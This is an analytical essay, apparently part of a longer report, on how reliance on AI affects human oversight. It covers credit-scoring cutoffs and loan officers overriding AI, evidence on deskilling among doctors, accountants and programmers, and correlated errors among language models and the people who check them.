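If an investigation costs 1 cent per dollar lent and identifies half of the defaulters, it saves more than it costs only when the expected repayment rate is below 98%. Just above that cutoff, the lender approves everyone, and 2 borrowers in 100 default. Just below it, the lender investigates and turns away one of those two, so only 1 in 99 approved borrowers defaults. The default rate therefore roughly doubles at the cutoff.

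Keys and colleagues had mainly used data on loans that lenders sold, which cannot show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders kept. In their data, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not. They also found that the state laws had no effect on that share. The laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, so they could have changed the pattern at 620 without affecting resale.

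In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman discuss data from a single lender that their opponents had used to defend the original result. At a credit score of 620, the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points, from more than 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Such a small change in resale seems unlikely to have caused such a large change in defaults. The cutoff also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying.

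Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, maintain that resale did weaken screening, but specifically for subprime loans with little documentation. They found that both the share of loans lenders sold and how quickly they sold them had an effect. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out these loans, because deciding how much documentation to demand is itself part of screening.

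Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cutoff is more convincing. Lenders had a documented reason to treat people on either side of a credit score of 620 differently, so the jump in defaults does not show that resale made them careless. Resale may still have done harm, and the main tests by Rajan and colleagues do not depend on the cutoff. Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at borrowers just above 620 and that those borrowers defaulted more often. They disagree about whether the lighter screening was negligence or a sensible way to save effort.

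### Separating scores from resale

The subprime episode is an imperfect guide to AI because lenders' incentives changed along with their methods. Distant investors could verify credit scores, which made loans easier to sell. Lenders that sold their loans then had little reason to learn anything about borrowers that the scores did not cover. A lender that uses AI but keeps its loans still loses money when it misjudges a borrower, so it has more reason to pay for a second review.

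In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people study less because AI advice already answers much of their question. Subprime lenders had no such answer, and according to Rajan and colleagues, they stopped collecting soft information because investors would not pay for it. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether a more accurate score would have led lenders to neglect soft information.

The problem in the numerical example can also arise without resale, in any model that learns from cases people have already filtered, if the filtering then stops. Suppose an AI learns to rate builders on a street where neighbours have long driven out the worst ones. It might rate builders with a van, a website and five years in business as nearly always reliable. If the neighbours then stop sharing what they know, bad builders with all three can stay in business, and the AI will overrate them until their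 failures appear in its data, which in mortgage lending can take years.

### Loan officers who can overrule an AI

Scoring and resale changed together before 2008, so newer studies that directly compare loan officers with automated systems are more useful evidence about AI. In several of them, the automated system did better. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Liu in which a machine-learning model outperformed officers at a small-business lender, partly because the officers used less of the available hard information. In a study of US car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, human underwriters did worse partly because they underpriced loans to win business.

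Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers made the decisions until 2020 and an AI made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. Because of a cap on interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the AI began to reject too many applicants. The company therefore hired officers again and gave them the final decision. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and at what rate. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour.

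The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. Their changes reduced profits by an average of about 0.5% of the money borrowed, though they improved on the AI's recommendation in 52% of cases. Officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as details of the borrower's supply chain, family support or lawsuits. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, didn't know the industry or made the decision late on a Friday, when they might have a weekly target to meet.

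These are correlations, and the profit under the AI's recommendations is an estimate. The comparison also covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses that officers prevented by rejecting applicants the AI would have accepted. Incentives also mattered. After the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations in July 2024, soft information added more value and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. But tiredness and complicated applications did more harm, perhaps because the new policy demanded more thought.

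Experiments give stronger evidence that loan officers can help. Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of lenders more freedom to depart from an automated system's recommendations on trade credit, which lets firms buy goods now and pay later. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced credit risk on average, especially for private companies without social media accounts, about which an automated system would probably have less data. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

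Loan officers may be most valuable when the economy changes faster than the model. Khoei studied US car lenders that automated some decisions and left others to people. The share of automated decisions jumped at certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers on either side of those scores, before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Before the pandemic, the two methods performed about equally well for these borrowers, whose scores were fairly high. After it began, automated loans defaulted more often relative to loans that people had approved.

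The human underwriters had responded to the crisis by lending less and for shorter periods. According to Khoei, they also anticipated layoffs in vulnerable industries and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Lenders charged relatively more for the automated loans, which may explain some of the extra defaults. As at a score of 620, the comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the same scores, though Khoei found borrowers' characteristics were similar on both sides.

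Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with those that used both methods, and found that the extra defaults came mainly from borrowers with low incomes and low scores. Jansen and colleagues had found that, in ordinary times, automation's advantage was greatest among borrowers with low scores. A lender that tested the two methods before 2020 might reasonably have automated its decisions about low-score borrowers, and soon afterwards needed people to make them.

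Lenders that still employed underwriters sent them only slightly more applications during the pandemic, because the existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow and expensive. When the Chinese lender wanted human judgment again in 2023, it too had to recruit, and none of its new officers had worked there before the AI took over.

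## Loss of skill among experts who work with AI

Unlike the Chinese lender, an organisation that keeps its experts while an AI does much of their work does not have to hire new ones when it wants human judgment again. But those experts may have become worse at working alone, and a doctor who does well only with the AI cannot independently check it.

### Forgetting, never learning and trying less hard

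Deskilling is a decline in a person's unaided ability after a tool takes over a task. People often also use the word for never learning a skill, or for having a skill but not using it. Suppose a hospital's tumour-detection software fails for a day. One radiologist, who has relied on it for ten years, has forgotten what a faint tumour looks like, a younger colleague who trained with it never learned, and a third could still find the tumour but, out of habit, doesn't look hard enough. Only the first is deskilled in the strict sense.

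The patient's tumour goes unnoticed in each case, but the causes differ in whom they affect and how they develop.

| Cause | Who is affected | How unaided performance changes | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting through disuse | People who once had the skill | Falls slowly as practice lapses | Renewed practice |
| Never learning | Newcomers | Stays below that of people who trained without AI | Training they missed |
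| Lower effort | Anyone used to the AI | Falls as soon as the AI is missing | Attention, or a reason to try |

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how well people performed before they had AI, compare them with similar people who never used it, and test them again some time after the AI was removed. Paying participants for correct answers would also help, because it can restore effort but not a forgotten skill. Few studies do more than one or two of these.

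### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen and ran on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards.

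The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At face value, this would mean that doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small.

A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

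The drop was also very uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the centres that started highest.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the fall was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that this result is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the study may have been too small to confirm a fall of this size, which weakens the objection. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

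Even on days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload or healthier patients would also have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of experience, had used the AI for only about three months, and still worked without it on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off, which would be a loss of effort rather than skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the finding a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but does not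 demonstrate it.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger, a measure that relied on doctors' estimates of size rather than laboratory results. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

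| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Part of this increase remained in the last phase, when their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about the same as before they had AI (3% higher, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 34% higher). Some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

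The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Three of the six found polyps more often after using the AI than before, and three less often. The group's odds of finding one were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The trial therefore cannot rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors' results while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If these doctors never came to rely on the AI, that could explain why losing it had little effect.

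Pedersen and colleagues think their results may differ from the Polish ones because of when the doctors were tested. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone. If the Polish drop was a lapse of effort, it might have disappeared once doctors could no longer expect the AI back the next day.

However, switching between working with and without AI does not always make doctors worse at detection without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, where doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it, matched for patients' characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before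 the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, while the others showed no significant change.

This study covers a much longer period than the Polish one, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Doctors can also improve through three years of ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. *Reply to Henry and East* suggests that doctors may have learned something from the AI that they then used without it, and calls for large, long-term studies.

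One study of experienced doctors found a drop that may have had other causes, and two found none but could have missed a modest one. This is too little evidence to conclude that AI makes experienced endoscopists lose skill at finding adenomas.

### Accountants after a decade of automation

The best evidence of forgetting involves older software and a much longer period. An IT services company used a program to automate the accounting for its fixed assets, which are things such as equipment that a firm keeps for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied what happened after managers decided to remove it. The accountants had used the program for more than ten years and no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

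*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes how the company's staff lost their skills. As the company relied more on the program, staff paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. Workers and managers may not notice such a loss, so they may see no reason to correct it.

This case study covers one company and has no comparison group. According to an interview published by Aalto University, the researchers heard about the software's removal when someone mentioned it in passing. Companies seldom remove software that works, so similar losses of skill elsewhere could easily stay hidden.

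### Beginners who learn less

A beginner who relies on AI may do good work without learning how to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python code library. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half of the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the code. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

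The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had not scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The researchers think this is because engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they practised debugging while the others did not.

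Scores also varied with how the engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are small. The engineers also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more eager to learn.

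A school experiment avoided this problem by assigning students to different kinds of AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot that would give answers, another with a tutor that gave hints and included guidance from teachers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports the results:

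| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who used the tutor avoided the harm, but they did no better in the exam than those without AI, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people received feedback on how much thinking they were leaving to an AI. Their later unaided scores were close to, but not higher than, those of people who had no AI.

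Two studies of people at work are more encouraging. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI suggested replies during live conversations. When the AI was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of their productivity gains. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and use the lesson with the next customer, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

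*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three trainee endoscopists who learned with AI and three who learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though many of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors had learned to look more thoroughly because of the AI's frequent alerts.

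This difference is less reliable than it looks with 6,000 patients, because it depends on only six doctors and endoscopists vary widely. Before the experienced Norwegian doctors had AI, their individual detection rates ranged from 12% to 37%. Two groups of three doctors could easily differ by 5 percentage points even if they had all trained the same way.

### Giving up sooner

Experiments lasting a few minutes can show whether people stop trying, but not whether they forget a skill through disuse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants solved problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while others worked without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.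 Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

| Trial | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so the group without AI lost more of its weak members. The second trial excluded people using a test they took before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading trial.

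A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the AI users may have done worse because they tried less hard, or because the others had just practised on a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The AI users' higher skipping rates suggest that effort was at least part of the cause, since there was no penalty for guessing. In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect motivation.

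In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 participants over four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged alone whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

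The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items under discussion by 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items, tested straight after the discussion, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

The ratings at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because participants had not just been using the chatbot. These fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. Much of the larger fall may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. The study gives good reason to doubt that the chatbot taught people to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that it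 made them permanently worse at it.

People may not realise how much they depend on the AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game better with AI help but showed no reliable advantage once they played alone. They still rated their unaided performance higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. An employer could also overestimate people's unaided skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it.

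### Catching errors over a whole career

Some of this evidence is directly about catching errors. The junior engineers who used AI were worst at diagnosing faulty code, the news readers missed more fakes right after using the chatbot, and the accountants had become less careful in assessing their software's output. None of these studies tested whether professionals who have used AI for years catch fewer of its mistakes than they once would have. The colonoscopy studies measured a related skill, how well doctors find adenomas. A doctor who cannot find an adenoma alone will not notice when the AI misses it.

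*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) distinguishes between correcting someone's false beliefs with AI help and improving that person's accuracy on new claims. Rani and colleagues' chatbot corrected false beliefs but did not improve users' ability to judge new claims, which a verification network needs people to have.

Short experiments could overstate how much skill experts lose over a career. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Their participants had nothing to lose by skipping a fraction problem, whereas a doctor who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. Professionals also keep working, and some will relearn a skill when they need it.

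These studies could also understate the loss of skill. The engineers in Anthropic's trial missed about half an hour of practice, while someone who uses AI from the start of their career could miss years. Since experienced people may keep most of their skills, a profession could go on catching errors reliably until they retire.

Suppose that the oldest 5% of a profession retires each year, and that every replacement has trained with AI and catches a quarter fewer errors, roughly the gap in the engineers' quiz scores. The profession would catch about 1% fewer errors after one year and about 12.5% fewer after ten, when half of its members would be replacements. The quiz doesn't measure whether the gap would last through a career, but if it did, the decline would be too gradual for most employers to notice from one year to the next.

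A trial that assigned new professionals to work with or without AI for ten years would give a much better answer, but few employers or trainees would agree to go without AI for that long. Researchers could instead compare people who happen to use AI with people who don't, but professionals who have never worked with AI will become harder to find. Research on Stack Overflow has a similar problem, because no unaffected sites remain for comparison.

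## Why checkers who use AI miss the AI's errors

Even experts whose skills have not declined can miss an AI's error if they see its verdict before forming their own, or if they rely on the same misleading source as the AI.

### Why independence can matter more than accuracy

Suppose five people check a report that contains an error, and each of them misses such errors 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the error about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Now suppose that an AI summary they have all read, or some other shared influence, makes all five miss the same 20% of errors, and that each independently misses 25% of the rest. Each still misses 40% of errors overall (20% plus a quarter of the other 80%), so testing any one checker would show no difference. But the chance that all five miss an error has risen from about 1% to about 20%.

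In general, if a shared source misleads everyone in a fraction c of cases, and each of n checkers independently misses a fraction q of the rest, the chance that nobody catches an error is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Extra checkers reduce only the second term.

| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |
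| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

Better training has the same limit. If the five people with the shared source learned to miss only 6% of the remaining errors, each would miss about 25% of errors overall, but the group would still miss 20%. Five independent checkers who each miss 40% would miss only about 1% as a group.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this formula to language models and shows that testing checkers in pairs cannot show how often a whole panel fails. For example, if three checkers each miss half of all errors, and any two of them both miss a quarter, the results for pairs are the same as for independent checkers. All three might then miss an eighth of the errors, as independent checkers would, but they might also all miss a quarter, or never all miss the same one.

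### Cascades and monoculture

Checkers can share errors by copying each other. In an information cascade, people judge one after another, seeing earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Eventually it makes sense for each person to ignore their own evidence and follow the earlier verdicts.

Suppose neighbours decide in turn whether a builder is honest, and each has a private impression that is right two times out of three. If the first two call him honest, the third does best to agree even if her own impression is bad, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth neighbour therefore learns nothing from her verdict, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The first two are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so the neighbours end up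 agreeing on the wrong verdict one time in five, however many of them there are. If 101 neighbours wrote down their impressions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

An AI verdict that everyone sees first can start a cascade immediately. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and each neighbour alone is wrong a third of the time, each does best to follow the AI even when she disagrees. The neighbours then all repeat the AI's verdict, so they are also wrong 10% of the time and their agreement adds no evidence. Fifteen neighbours who judged independently and took a vote would be right 91% of the time, and a larger group would do better.

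Algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms that fail on the same cases. They can then make the same errors even when nobody sees anyone else's verdict. Chen traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan. If three banks use one credit score and it underrates an applicant, all three refuse the loan. A fake review that Amazon's software repeats in a summary can mislead every shopper who relies on that summary. Asking a second company's AI would help if the two systems made different mistakes.

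### How often language models make the same mistake

The most direct recent measurement is in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, two models both accepted about 13% of the false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

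Pairing models from different families, such as those of different developers, hardly helped. One test read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their answers. Errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. With only two checkers, individual accuracy matters about as much as independence, and the models varied widely in accuracy.

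Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have certainly made an error. But the test misses models that consistently give the wrong answer.

Chen's study covers larger groups and stronger models, including leading ones from mid-2026. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical method, based on how strongly errors correlated between pairs of models, predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may reflect bad grading, since a faulty answer key can mark every model wrong. The best model scored only 84%, although leading models scored above 95% on this test in 2025.

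Whether models share a failure can also depend on how the question is asked. On 79 science questions, Chen found ten that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers. When they could choose from a list of answers, at least one model got each question right. With a list, some model in a large group will often guess correctly.

Models that get the same question wrong often give the same wrong answer. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote couldn't identify which. Some wrong options tempt everybody, so a high figure doesn't by itself show that models are unusually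 alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a wrong option about twice as often as expected by chance, though the comparison covered only 14 or 15 questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth roughly

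n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

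People share errors too, but apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, nine people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 3.5 independent votes, while nine models with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth 1.3.

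### People who answer with an AI's help

People who follow an AI repeat its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar tendency among people who judge the work of AI systems.

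In the study, 416 online raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI had lied or whether a plan for a robot was dangerous. Some raters worked without AI help. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short justification. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in answers where its confidence was high, for raters to accept or edit. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted.

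| Share of questions answered correctly | Alone | With Sonnet's three answers | With Gemini's filled-in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet by itself got about 347 wrong. People working alone answered 127 of those correctly, while people who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered only 71 correctly. But the suggestions helped people correctly answer about 48 more of the questions that Sonnet got right. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the rise in questions that both people and Sonnet got wrong, from 220 to 276.

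People still missed the AI's errors when they were shown several answers. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right one. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps its justification for the wrong answer was more convincing. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself. People recognised 90% of dangerous robot plans alone, but only 81% with Sonnet's help and 85% with Gemini's.

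Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and cannot confirm from their records that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a less able group should have done worse on all kinds of question. The assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if people were following the AI.

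The effects also varied greatly by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web for those questions, but the version of Sonnet that the researchers tested alone could.

### Programmers who check and still miss the defect

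People can also miss an AI's errors while working hard to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

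Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the missed defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero.

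In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. The second of these is hardly an independent check, since an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may misunderstand it again. In 40 cases they tested something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the remaining two defects in other ways.)

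Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, which is one reason fading skill would make this problem worse. Feedback may also have helped. After the first three tasks, participants learned how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when there was one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues regard it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, people would get fewer reminders to look closely as AI became more reliable, and they might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

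The study had no group reviewing human-written code, so it can't show how much of the problem is specific to AI. Success also depended heavily on the defect, with participants fixing 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another task.

### When AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

An AI's errors can also return to it through its training data, for example when reviewers imitate its summaries. A false claim then seems to have many independent sources.

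The companion model by Acemoglu and colleagues describes such a loop. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence about some number, and no new evidence arrives later. People then repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's beliefs, and its output influences them in turn:

a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t)

p(t+1) = (1 − β)·s(t) + β·a(t)

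Here a is the AI's output, and m is the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by how heavily each person counts in the training data. ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. A person's belief p combines the AI's output with s, the average belief of the people they listen to, and β is how much they rely on the AI.

Everyone eventually agrees, and the ideal final belief is the plain average of all the original evidence. Suppose one community is twice as large as another, so its evidence should have 67% of the influence on that belief. Suppose also that people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own community as to someone in the other, and that everyone takes half of their belief from the AI. The equations then give the larger community the following influence.

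| | AI updates fast (ρ = 0.1) | AI updates slowly (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 76% |
| AI trained on both in proportion to size | 70% | 68% |
| AI trained 90% on the larger community | 85% | 89% |

An AI with suitable training data therefore brings people closer to the right answer, while one that overweights the larger community moves them further from it. But designers seldom know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no range of training weights improves learning across many possible divisions and levels of reliance unless the AI updates more slowly than some threshold. A fast-updating AI learns from beliefs that social contact and its own earlier output have distorted, while a slow one stays closer to what people originally reported.

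In the model, local aggregators are more robust than a global one. Suppose each community has first-hand evidence about a different topic, such as its own hospital. A local aggregator, such as a newspaper or a specialised AI, trains only on the community with evidence about its topic. Two such aggregators improve learning about both topics, however fast they update. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the AI gives a community the same weight on both topics. Raising that weight helps on the topic the community knows about and hurts on the other.

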